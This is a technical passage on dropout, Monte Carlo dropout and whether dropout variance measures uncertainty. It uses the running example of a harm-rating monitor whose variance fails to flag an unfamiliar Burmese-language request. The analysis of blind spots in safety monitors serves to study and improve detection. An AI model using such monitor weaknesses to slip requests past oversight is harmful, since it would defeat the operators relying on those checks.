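What dropout does to the weights is easiest to work out for linear regression. Suppose that a model predicts a number $y_i$ for example $i$ as a weighted sum of features $x_{ij}$, with weights $w_j$, and that training applies dropout to the features. The randomised prediction is

$$\tilde y_i = \sum_j w_j\,\frac{r_{ij}\,x_{ij}}{1-p}.$$

Its average over masks is the ordinary prediction $\sum_j w_j x_{ij}$. The mask $r_{ij}$ has variance $p(1-p)$, and dividing it by $1-p$ turns this into $p/(1-p)$. The masks are independent, so the variances add up, and $\tilde y_i$ has variance $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_{ij}^2$. An average squared error is always the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance. Summing over the examples gives

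$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i (y_i - \tilde y_i)^2 \;=\; \sum_i \Bigl(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is a penalty on large weights and contains no randomness. Minimizing their sum is a form of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the error, except that here the penalty on each feature's weight is also proportional to the sum of that feature's squared values. The factor $p/(1-p)$ rises from 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 to 1 at a rate of 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues give the same result, but their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, not of dropping it.

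The penalty also makes co-adaptation concrete. Suppose that two features always have the same value, and that both equal 1 on an example where $y = 1$. Weights of 10 and −9 predict it perfectly, and so do weights of 0.5 and 0.5. In the first pair, each weight corrects for the other. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the penalty is $100 + 81 = 181$ for the first pair and 0.5 for the second.

With a single feature, the best weight under dropout is exactly $1-p$ times the ordinary least-squares weight. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of examples, because the error and the penalty grow in proportion to each other. A ridge penalty of fixed size, by contrast, has less effect as the number of examples grows.

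Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, extend the analysis to generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. A simple activation probe is a logistic regression on a language model's activations, so this case covers the simplest monitors. For logistic regression the penalty is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\sum_j x_{ij}^2\,w_j^2,$$

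where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. The approximation comes from a second-order Taylor expansion. It is usually close, but somewhat too large for predictions near 0.5 and too small for very confident ones.

The new factor $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. A weight therefore has a small penalty if its feature is absent from most examples and the predictions are confident wherever it is present. If a word occurs in only ten requests, all of which the monitor scores at 0.99, the factor sums to about 0.1 over those requests. For a common word in 5,000 requests that score 0.7, the sum is 1,050, so the same weight has a penalty about ten thousand times as large. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active.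 On test examples with an active useful feature, dropout reached an accuracy of 73%, against 66% for a standard ridge-type penalty. They add that a rare feature benefits only if it works together with other features to make the prediction confident, which fits poorly with the original motive for dropout.

The penalty is computed without labels, so Wager and colleagues could estimate it partly from unlabelled film reviews, which improved their classifier. For the same reason, a confident prediction lowers the penalty whether it is right or wrong. The penalty also shrinks weights, which pulls predictions toward 0.5, so the net effect on a monitor's confidence depends on the data.

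The theory is less complete for deeper networks. Srivastava and colleagues note that averaging out the masks exactly is hard even for logistic regression, and that the usual approximations get worse with each added layer. The derivations also average over masks, whereas real training draws one mask at a time. *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024) says the literature still lacks a theory of training without this averaging.

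The penalty view of dropout helps to explain which weights a network learns. After training, a single pass through the network gives one output for the Burmese request and no indication of how far to trust it. But the penalty is built from a variance for each training input, $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 x_{ij}^2$, and an engineer could compute the same quantity for a new input. In the example with four units, it would be $4 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 21$. Training directly reduces this variance only on the training inputs, so there is some hope that it would be larger on unfamiliar ones. That leaves open whether the variance measures uncertainty.

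### Dropout as an approximate posterior

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) argues that dropout approximates Bayesian inference. The posterior $P(\omega \mid X, Y)$ gives the probability of each setting $\omega$ of the weights, given the training inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$. A Bayesian prediction averages over all the settings, and the variation in their predictions for an input measures the model's uncertainty. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and makes $q$ as close to the posterior as its form allows.

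Gal and Ghahramani choose a $q$ that looks like dropout. Each weight matrix is

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(r_i),$$

where $M_i$ is a fixed matrix and $r_i$ is a random mask of zeros and ones. Multiplying by the mask sets randomly chosen columns of $M_i$ to zero. Column $j$ holds the weights on the output of unit $j$ in the layer below, so zeroing that column has the same effect as dropping that unit. To draw a network from $q$ is to draw a dropout mask.

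The next step is to find the matrices $M_i$ that bring $q$ closest to the posterior. Closeness here means the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising the divergence from the posterior amounts to minimising

$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log P(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\omega)\,\|\,P(\omega)\bigr),$$

where $P(\omega)$ is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data. This expression no longer contains the posterior itself.

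The first term measures how badly networks drawn from $q$ fit the data. Drawing one mask for each training example gives an unbiased estimate of this term, which is the loss that ordinary dropout training computes. The second term keeps $q$ near the prior. With a Gaussian prior, it is approximately a constant plus a multiple of the sum of the squared entries of the $M_i$. This is weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that engineers commonly add to the loss. Training a network with dropout and weight decay is therefore a form of approximate Bayesian inference.

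The second term, the KL divergence from a Gaussian prior, is infinite for a distribution that puts columns at exactly zero. In an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) replace the exact values with Gaussians so narrow that a computer would round their width to zero, and use an approximation that holds for large numbers of hidden units.

Matching the two versions of weight decay also gives a value for the noise in the data. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the weight decay, $N$ the number of training examples, and $l$ the prior length-scale, a number that expresses how slowly the designer expects the function to vary. The precision $\tau$, which is one divided by the variance of the noise, is then

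$$\tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

Gal and Ghahramani write this as $\tau = pl^2/(2N\lambda)$ because their $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit. With a dropout rate of 0.1, a length-scale of 1, a thousand examples and a weight decay of 0.0001, the precision $\tau$ is 4.5 and the noise variance $1/\tau$ is about 0.22. The designer has to choose the length-scale. In their regression benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani fixed it, usually at 0.01, and searched for the $\tau$ that worked best on held-out data.

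The argument covers networks of any depth with any nonlinearity, provided that dropout comes before every layer of weights, so the activation function does not have to be a CDF. This mathematical argument supports the link from dropout to uncertainty, but there is little support for the link from CDFs to dropout.

The second link is also disputable. The training data shape the matrices $M_i$, but the designer normally fixes how often each column is set to zero, so critics doubt that the resulting distribution should be called a posterior. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) gives another Bayesian interpretation, in which the noise is part of the prior and dropout training is an approximate search for the single most probable set of weights. That interpretation does not by itself make the spread of outputs across test-time passes a measure of the network's uncertainty.

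### Monte Carlo dropout

If $q$ is a reasonable approximation of the posterior, we can average over it just by keeping the dropout masks on after training, a method called Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. For a network that predicts a number, it works as follows.

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay in the ordinary way.
2. For a new input, draw a fresh mask for every layer that had dropout in training, and run the network.
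3. Repeat this $T$ times to get outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$.
4. Report the mean of the outputs as the prediction, and their variance plus $1/\tau$ as the uncertainty.

In symbols,

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2 - \bar y^2 .$$

Suppose that five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.1. Their mean is 2.1 and their variance is 0.04. Adding the noise variance of 0.22 from the example above gives a total of 0.26. Most of this total does not depend on the input, because the noise variance $1/\tau$ is the same for every input. That term can help make the stated uncertainty correct on average, but only the spread of the passes could separate a Burmese request from an English one.

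The method is appealing largely because it works on any network that already has dropout, with no retraining. Gal (2016) develops the theory further in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, which describes this uncertainty information as coming "for free" with existing models and includes medical diagnosis and self-driving cars among the safety problems where it could help. At test time, however, a hundred passes take up to a hundred times the computation of one. The passes can run in parallel, and if only the last layer has dropout, the earlier layers need to run just once.

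Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. For an alarm, 10 may be too few. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from 10 passes has a standard error of about 47% of the true variance, compared with about 14% for 100 passes. A request near the threshold could set off the alarm one time and not the next.

### Two requests with the same average

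A monitor outputs a probability of harm, so each pass gives a probability $\pi_t$, and the average $\bar\pi$ is the monitor's score. There are several ways to turn the passes into an uncertainty. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the average,

$$H(\bar\pi) = -\bar\pi\log_2\bar\pi - (1-\bar\pi)\log_2(1-\bar\pi).$$

Subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes from the entropy of the averaged prediction leaves the mutual information $I$. This is the same disagreement term used for deep ensembles, with passes in place of separately trained networks. It is called mutual information because it measures how much we would learn from the label about which of the sampled networks is right.

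The invented figures below show five passes on each of two requests.

| | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm on each pass | 0.18, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, 0.21 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.95 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Average entropy of the passes | 0.72 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.001 bits | 0.59 bits |

The two requests have the same average score and predictive entropy but different mutual information. On request A, every thinned network gives about a one-in-five chance of harm, as a good monitor would for a kind of request that one annotator in five objects to. On request B, four thinned networks give a probability of harm near 0 and the fifth gives one near 1. If dropout is a good approximation to the posterior, the uncertainty is aleatoric for request A and epistemic for request B, so B is the one to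 send to a human reviewer.

Gal and Ghahramani suggest predictive entropy and the variation ratio for classification. The variation ratio is the share of passes whose result differs from the most common one. With a cut-off at 0.5, it is 0 for request A and 0.2 for request B. It doesn't reflect how far each score is from the cut-off, so five passes with scores of 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 would also give 0.2.

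### The original experiments

In the largest experiment in the 2016 paper, Gal and Ghahramani compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten regression datasets, such as house prices in Boston and the strength of concrete. They scored each method by the log-likelihood of held-out data, which is high when predictions are accurate and the stated uncertainty is the right size. MC dropout had the best average score on all ten. The test examples were random samples from the same datasets as the training examples, so the results are evidence about the size of the uncertainty on familiar inputs, but not about the detection of unfamiliar ones. Part of MC dropout's high score may also come from the constant noise term, which they tuned for the same score. On the Boston data, the same procedure with a dropout rate of zero, where every pass is identical, scored −2.59, not far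 below MC dropout's −2.46.

To test unfamiliar inputs, they used measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, which rise over the years and vary with the seasons. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on the earlier part of about 200 data points and had them predict beyond it. All the models failed to predict the seasonal wave. Far past the training data, a ReLU network with the usual single pass predicted a clearly wrong value with no indication of uncertainty. With MC dropout, the same network was still wrong, but the spread of predictions across its passes grew with distance from the data, much like the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model for curves.

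The uncertainty of a network with hyperbolic tangent units stayed bounded however far the prediction went. Gal and Ghahramani plotted the other models' uncertainty as a band of two standard deviations around the prediction, but they used eight for this network so that the band would be visible. They attributed the difference to the fact that the hyperbolic tangent levels off for large inputs, while the ReLU does not. The hyperbolic tangent is a stretched CDF and so fits the CDF reading better than the ReLU, but in this experiment the network that used it gave a weaker warning of unfamiliar inputs.

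The ReLU network's growing band is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset with a single input variable. Inputs farther from the training data were also larger, and in a linear model larger inputs increase the dropout variance even where training data are plentiful. The plot therefore cannot show whether distance from the training data or input size widened the band.

The classification experiment used a small image network trained on handwritten digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5. Gal and Ghahramani showed it twelve pictures of a digit 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes on each. The network labelled the first five pictures as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On the upright digit, the scores for class 1 were well above the others on every pass. On the pictures it labelled as 5, the scores of the top classes overlapped, and the probability of a 5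 ranged from near 0 to near 1 across passes. An average or a single pass would not have shown this variation, and they conclude that a person should label such a picture.

The network had dropout only before its last layer, as was common in image networks, although the theory requires it before every layer. All 100 passes therefore used the same features $a_j$ and differed only in which of them reached the final weighted sums. The variance of each class's score before the softmax is exactly the one from linear regression, $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2 a_j^2$, where the $w_j$ are the class's final weights. At a dropout rate of 0.5 this is $\sum_j w_j^2 a_j^2$, which can be computed in one pass without sampling.

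The experiment is a demonstration on a single digit, with no false-alarm rate or comparison against plain softmax confidence. Gal and Ghahramani single out the two pictures labelled 5 as cases of extreme uncertainty. They do not discuss whether the spread of outputs across the passes would have flagged the five pictures labelled 7, which were also misclassified.

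## Why dropout variance need not rise on unfamiliar inputs

With dropout only before the last layer, as in the experiment with rotated digits, the variance across passes for features $h_j$ and weights $w_j$ is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2\,h_j^2 .$$

A linear layer is also one of the few models whose Bayesian posterior has an exact formula, so we can compute the quantity that dropout is supposed to approximate and compare it with dropout's estimate.

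### A feature that never appeared in training

Suppose a monitor rates the harmfulness of requests on a numerical scale. Its last layer receives two features, one that responds to English words and one that responds to Burmese script. All 100 training requests are in English and, for simplicity, have the features $h = (1, 0)$. The ratings contain noise with variance 1, and each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The dropout rate is 0.1, and training produced the weights $w = (2, 0)$.

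*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, gives the exact posterior for this kind of model. The weights have the covariance matrix $(X^\top X + I)^{-1}$, where each row of $X$ holds the features of one training example and $I$ is the identity matrix. Here $X^\top X$ has 100 in its first entry and zeros everywhere else, so the Bayesian variance of the prediction is

$$\frac{h_1^2}{101} + h_2^2 .$$

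The 100 English requests shrink the first term but leave the second at the full variance of the prior. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas, not measured on a network.

| Features of the new request | Seen in training? | Bayesian variance | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 times | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| (3, 0) | Only at a third of this size | 0.09 | 4.0 |
| (0, 3) | Never | 9 | 0 |

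The Bayesian variance is about 900 times as large on the Burmese request as on a familiar English one. The dropout variance is smaller on the Burmese request than on the English one, so a threshold low enough to flag the Burmese request would also flag every English request.

The second weight's feature was never active during training, so the training loss does not depend on that weight, and weight decay shrinks it to zero. Without weight decay, the weight would keep its random starting value, and the dropout variance on Burmese requests would depend on that value.

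Real data contain features like this. In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every image, so they are always zero. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that the exact posterior for a weight on such a pixel is its prior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay sets the weight to zero. The same applies to any direction in which the training data don't vary. They checked this on small networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior. Along directions in which the digits barely vary, the sampled weights almost exactly matched the prior, and the weights from ordinary training were close to zero.

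The two-feature example proves that dropout variance can fall on an unfamiliar input, but whether it falls in a real monitor depends on the $h$ that the hidden layers produce.

### What hidden layers could change

A Burmese request is unlikely to leave the English feature at exactly zero. If the hidden layers mapped the request to (3, 3), the dropout variance would be 4.0, nine times the value for a familiar request, and the monitor would flag it. If they mapped it to (0.5, 3), the variance would be 0.11, and the request would look more familiar than the training data. The result depends on whether unfamiliar inputs make the heavily weighted features larger or smaller.

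In image networks, unfamiliar inputs often make the features smaller. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that the feature vector tends to be shorter for unseen images because training increases its length on the training images, although unrecognisable pictures can also activate a network strongly. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often converge to a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without using the input. If a monitor's features shrink, its score approaches its bias and the dropout variance shrinks as well.

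Dropout variance can also vary with factors that have little to do with familiarity. *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) applied MC dropout to a network that estimates the motion of gas around galaxies, and the spread across passes was larger for pixels that were brighter in hydrogen light.

MC dropout sometimes works well on unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a study by Padarian and colleagues in which a network predicted soil properties from spectra. On data from outside the training domain, MC dropout gave substantially wider and more reliable intervals than bootstrapping, which retrains a model on resampled data. The variance formula allows this result but does not guarantee it for other datasets.

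Dropout in earlier layers makes the features themselves vary between passes, so the simple formula no longer gives the whole variance. But silent features are still a problem. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a hidden unit that outputs zero on all the training data is like a black corner pixel.

### More data, same spread

A posterior should also narrow as evidence accumulates. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that duplicating a dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks, plus a regulariser such as weight decay. Copying every example the same number of times doesn't change that average, so the same weights remain the best. The distribution of masks doesn't change either, because the designer fixed the dropout rate in advance.

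In the two-feature example, using a hundred copies of the dataset (10,000 rows) reduces the Bayesian variance at (1, 0) from 0.01 to 0.0001 but leaves the dropout variance at 0.44.

Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and datasets do seldom grow by exact repetition. If someone has copied a file, the copies contain no new information, so ignoring them is correct and the Bayesian formula is wrong to treat each row as a separate observation. The lemma also keeps the regulariser fixed. But the Bayesian reading of dropout requires weaker weight decay as the dataset grows to keep the prior the same, as Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*.

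But the example works without either assumption. Suppose the company collects 9,900 new English requests with the same features and the same average rating, and weakens the weight decay as the theory requires. The Bayesian variance at (1, 0) again falls to 0.0001. The learned weight rises slightly, from 2 to 2.02, because the weaker weight decay shrinks it less, and the dropout variance rises from 0.44 to 0.45.

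With one active feature, the standard deviation across dropout passes is always $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the prediction. At a dropout rate of 0.1, this ratio is one third, regardless of how many requests the monitor was trained on. Osband and colleagues derive the same proportionality for a layer of $d$ units that together estimate an average, with a ratio of $\sqrt{p/(d(1-p))}$. This ratio shrinks as units are added, but it doesn't depend on the amount of data either.

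They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLUs on a simple regression task. Its dropout band didn't narrow as they added data, while the disagreement among networks trained on resampled data did. They are mainly interested in agents that learn by trial and error, which can explore by drawing one network from the posterior and taking the action that network rates highest. If the dropout rate is fixed, there is always some chance that the mask deletes the units that favour the better action, so the agent keeps choosing the worse one at a steady rate however much experience it has. Similarly, in a monitor, the variance on familiar requests never falls below some minimum, and the variance on an unfamiliar request has to exceed that minimum for the request to be noticed.

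### Learning the dropout rate

If the fixed dropout rate is the problem, the rate could be learned from the data instead. The Bayesian reading of dropout gives an objective for this, which adds to the usual loss a term that rewards the entropy of the mask, $H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This term pulls the rate towards 0.5, but it weakens relative to the loss as the dataset grows. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate goes to zero in the limit of infinite data, provided that every feature is active in the data. The dropout distribution then shrinks to a single point, as the exact posterior does.

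This answers the objection about duplicates, at least in the limit, but doesn't help with the Burmese request. In the two-feature example, Gal's objective gives a best rate below $10^{-50}$. The variance at (1, 0) is then practically zero, less than the exact 0.01. The variance at (0, 3) was already zero, and a separate rate for each feature would not change that. The entropy term would set the rate for the Burmese feature to 0.5, but dropping a weight of zero half the time has no effect on the output.

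In deeper networks, tuning the dropout rate had mixed results. Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at several dropout rates and compared the objective with the log-likelihood of held-out data. When Gal assumed a noise precision of 50, the two measures largely agreed on which rates were better. At a precision of 10, the objective was better with a rate of 0.5 than with no dropout, but the held-out log-likelihood was better with no dropout. *Deep Insights* offers several possible explanations. One is that the dropout rate may be part of the model rather than the approximation, in which case this objective is unsuitable for choosing it.

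*Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) made the dropout rate learnable by gradient descent. The method uses the random-threshold reading of the sigmoid. Dropping a unit with probability $p$ is the same as adding logistic noise to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and dropping the unit if the sum is positive. The method replaces this hard switch with a steep sigmoid, whose output changes smoothly with $p$, so training can adjust $p$ along with the weights. Here a CDF does help dropout produce uncertainty, but it describes the dropout mask rather than the activation function.

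They tested the method on noisy points around a straight line, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 training points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, they were between 0.2 and 0.4, and the spread across passes had fallen. The learned rates therefore fall as the amount of data grows, but slowly, since the network still dropped a fifth or more of its units with 10,000 points, which are ample for a straight line. Osband and colleagues add that nothing guarantees how fast the method approaches the exact answer or how close it gets.

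Gal and colleagues write that when the dropout rate $p$ is held constant, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which they describe as a degeneracy. But they measured the spread on test points from the same distribution as the training data, so their experiment doesn't show whether a learned rate makes unfamiliar inputs stand out. Each layer uses the same rate for every input, so any difference between an English and a Burmese request has to come from the features and weights, as with Rossi's learned threshold width $\beta$.

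### Between two clusters

Unfamiliar inputs can lie between two groups of familiar ones as well as far from the training data. Suppose a small monitor reads the average activation over the words of a request, and its training data contain purely English and purely Burmese requests. A request that switches between the languages would probably land between the two groups.

Foong and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and dropout after that layer, can't have raised variance in such a gap. The proof is short. The variance of the output is

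$$\mathbb{V}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\;\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(a_i(x)\bigr)^2 + \mathbb{V}[b],$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of unit $i$, $w_i$ is its randomly masked output weight and $b$ is the output bias. Each $a_i$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so the square of its ReLU is flat on one side and a rising parabola on the other. That curve is convex, meaning that it never bulges upward between two points, and a sum of convex curves is convex. Anywhere on the line between two inputs, the variance is therefore at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

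Dropout variance can also be much lower on unfamiliar inputs than on the training data. For example, if a network with two hidden units computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and its training data lie at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, a dropout rate of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.11 at both training points and exactly zero at $x = 0$, halfway between them.

The theorem holds for any prior, optimiser or dropout rate. Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is bad. To see how the exact posterior of a small neural network behaves, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points and compared MC dropout with HMC and with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network. With HMC and the Gaussian process, uncertainty was much higher between the clusters than at them, while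 with MC dropout it was as low between the clusters as at them.

A second hidden layer removes the restriction. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as desired on any bounded region. For example, the second layer could contain two units that respond only in the gap and always have equal outputs, with weights of 5 and −5. They cancel out when both survive, but when the mask removes one, the other shifts the output, so the variance rises only in the gap. The theorem fails if dropout also acts on the inputs, because the variance then can't be small at two points with very different predictions, however deep the network is. This is a problem for the Bayesian argument of Gal and Ghahramani, which requires dropout before every layer of weights, including the first.

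Training may not find the right variance even when the network can represent it. Foong and colleagues measured the ratio of the Gaussian process's standard deviation to that of dropout at 300 points along the line through the clusters. Dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters and somewhat underconfident at them, and extra layers didn't help. In another test, they set the initial weights so that the variance had the right shape, with a peak in the gap, but the peak disappeared when they trained the network as usual. They conclude that the training objective is at least partly responsible.

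This is unsurprising given the objective for dropout at a fixed rate, which is the average loss on the training data plus weight decay. A pair of units that is silent on all the training data has no effect on the loss, so weight decay shrinks both of its weights to zero, as happened with the Burmese feature.

Poor variance estimates of this kind can waste labelling effort. Foong and colleagues used 11,934 measurements from a ship's propulsion system. They started each model with five labelled examples, then added the example with the most uncertain prediction and its label, repeating this step 50 times. For comparison, they also ran each model with examples added at random.

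| Test error after 50 requests | Most uncertain examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (one-layer version) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| MC dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| MC dropout, two hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| MC dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MC dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by dropout variance tripled the error. The rule kept selecting examples from groups it had already sampled heavily, because the network's variance there didn't fall, and it left many other groups unsampled. A company that used the same rule to pick requests for human labelling might buy more labels for English requests and none for Burmese ones. With deeper networks, the rule did about as well as random choice, and with three layers it did slightly better.

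### A band that stays flat

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the gap on a wavy function of one input. They drew 15, 50 or 150 noisy training points from the range −1.3 to 1.3, excluding everything between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs each and a dropout rate of 0.15, so the one-layer theorem doesn't apply to it. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of HMC.

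The 95% bands of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network were narrow around the data and widened in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, and more noise widened it by about the same amount inside and outside the gap. In a second experiment, with two inputs, the training data surrounded a hole that contained ripples absent from the training data. The dropout network, now with 124 units per layer and 10,000 training points, made large errors in the hole, but its variance there was the same as elsewhere.

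Retraining the network from different random starts changed the predicted curve, but each band stayed flat. The curves differed most where there were no data. When Djupskås and colleagues pooled the passes from several starts, the combined band widened in the gap, and its shape was even closer to that of the Bayesian bands when they trained without dropout. This suggests that the useful signal came from the different starts, as in a deep ensemble, and that the dropout masks contributed little.

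The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. The Gaussian process used a squared-exponential kernel, and *Deep Insights* points out that choosing this kernel amounts to assuming in advance that uncertainty grows far from the data. The sampled Bayesian network used hyperbolic tangent units, while the dropout network used ReLUs. The dropout network may also have been too small at 32 units per layer, since Gal found that larger models give better uncertainty estimates. Another possible problem is that its dropout rate stayed at 0.15 as the data grew. Djupskås and colleagues themselves want more experiments before anyone rejects dropout.

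Their result is compatible with the widening band that Gal and Ghahramani found for carbon dioxide data, because the inputs there grew larger with distance from the data. In a gap in the middle of the range, the inputs are small and the band does not widen in the same way.

### Is the dropout distribution a posterior?

The two-feature example shows that the dropout distribution can differ greatly from the posterior. Under dropout, the weight on the English feature is 2.22 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its average is 2. The exact posterior is a Gaussian centred on 2.22 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Dropout therefore gives a 10% chance to a weight of 0, which is 22 standard deviations from the posterior's centre and which 100 training examples have ruled out.

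Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue fairly firmly in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that it is not. Their test model is a weighted sum of ten bumps, and the true curve that generated the data has exactly this form. Switching the ten weights on and off gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible models. None of these is the true model, so the dropout distribution assigns the true model zero probability.

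This objection is weak on its own, because a deep ensemble of five networks also gives zero probability to every other network and can still be useful. Le Folgoc and colleagues have a better argument, based on where the 1,024 models lie. Training fits one set of ten weights, and the other models are that same set with some weights replaced by zero. The spread among them therefore comes from the design of dropout and does not show which other curves would fit the data. They suggest that dropout changes the model itself by giving every weight an on-off switch with a fixed prior probability. A Bayesian would update the switch probabilities using the data, but MC dropout keeps sampling the switches from the prior.

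Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, examine whether the approximation is even well defined. Ghahramani had also co-written the original argument for MC dropout. The difficulty is the infinite KL divergence that Gal and Ghahramani had avoided with very narrow Gaussians. Gal's thesis had instead rounded all weights to a fine grid. Hron and colleagues prove that the two repairs agree. As the Gaussians get narrower or the grid gets finer, the divergence goes to infinity, but subtracting a constant that doesn't depend on the learned weights leaves the same finite quantity,

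$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log \frac{q(\omega)}{P(\omega)}\right],$$

which they call the quasi-KL divergence. Here $q$ gives the probability of each point in the dropout distribution, and $P$ is the density of the prior.

So the training objective makes sense, and its gradients are the ones that engineers already use. But the quasi-KL divergence can be negative, so it no longer measures a distance from the posterior. Hron and colleagues suggest that this may be why engineers have to tune settings such as the prior length-scale on held-out data. Whether minimising it gives a sensible approximation to the posterior remains, in their words, "the main open question".

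Variational Gaussian dropout, a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise, has a more serious problem. Its usual prior on each weight $w$ has a density proportional to $1/|w|$, which puts infinite mass near zero. Hron and colleagues show that the resulting posterior generally doesn't exist. They argue that the method can still give good results because its objective works as an ordinary penalty on the weights.

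### Judging the approximation by its predictions

Foong and colleagues write that, for nearly all tasks, the distribution over weights matters only through the predictions it produces, so a good approximation keeps the features of the exact predictions that the task needs. By that standard, the 1,024 isolated models are not a serious problem, but the missing uncertainty between clusters is, at least for a detector.

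The exact posterior doesn't always predict better either. Izmailov and colleagues report that a Bayesian average sampled with HMC classified ordinary photographs more than five percentage points better than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network. Silent features can explain such failures. If noise brightens the black corners of a digit image, a Bayesian network multiplies those pixels by random weights from the prior, which corrupts its prediction. An ordinary network has set those weights to zero, so the noise there has no effect. Izmailov and colleagues count MC dropout among the methods that perform well on altered inputs, and attribute this to its similarity to ordinary training.

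Exact inference doesn't guarantee good detection. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, studied infinitely wide networks, for which the posterior can be computed exactly. Under common choices of architecture, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data came from and was unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Small networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly. According to *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), detection depends on which functions the prior favours, and it is hard to write a prior that works well on inputs nobody has anticipated. The large Bayesian variance at (0, 3) also came from the prior. A prior variance of 0.001 on the Burmese weight would have given a variance of 0.009, slightly less than the variance on a familiar English request.

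The best weight for rating requests can therefore be a poor one for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If Burmese script has no bearing on whether a request is harmful, the right weight on that feature for the rating is zero. But with a weight of zero, dropping the feature doesn't change the output, so the spread across dropout passes gives the operator no sign that the monitor has never seen a Burmese request before.

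## Averaging a sigmoid over uncertain weights

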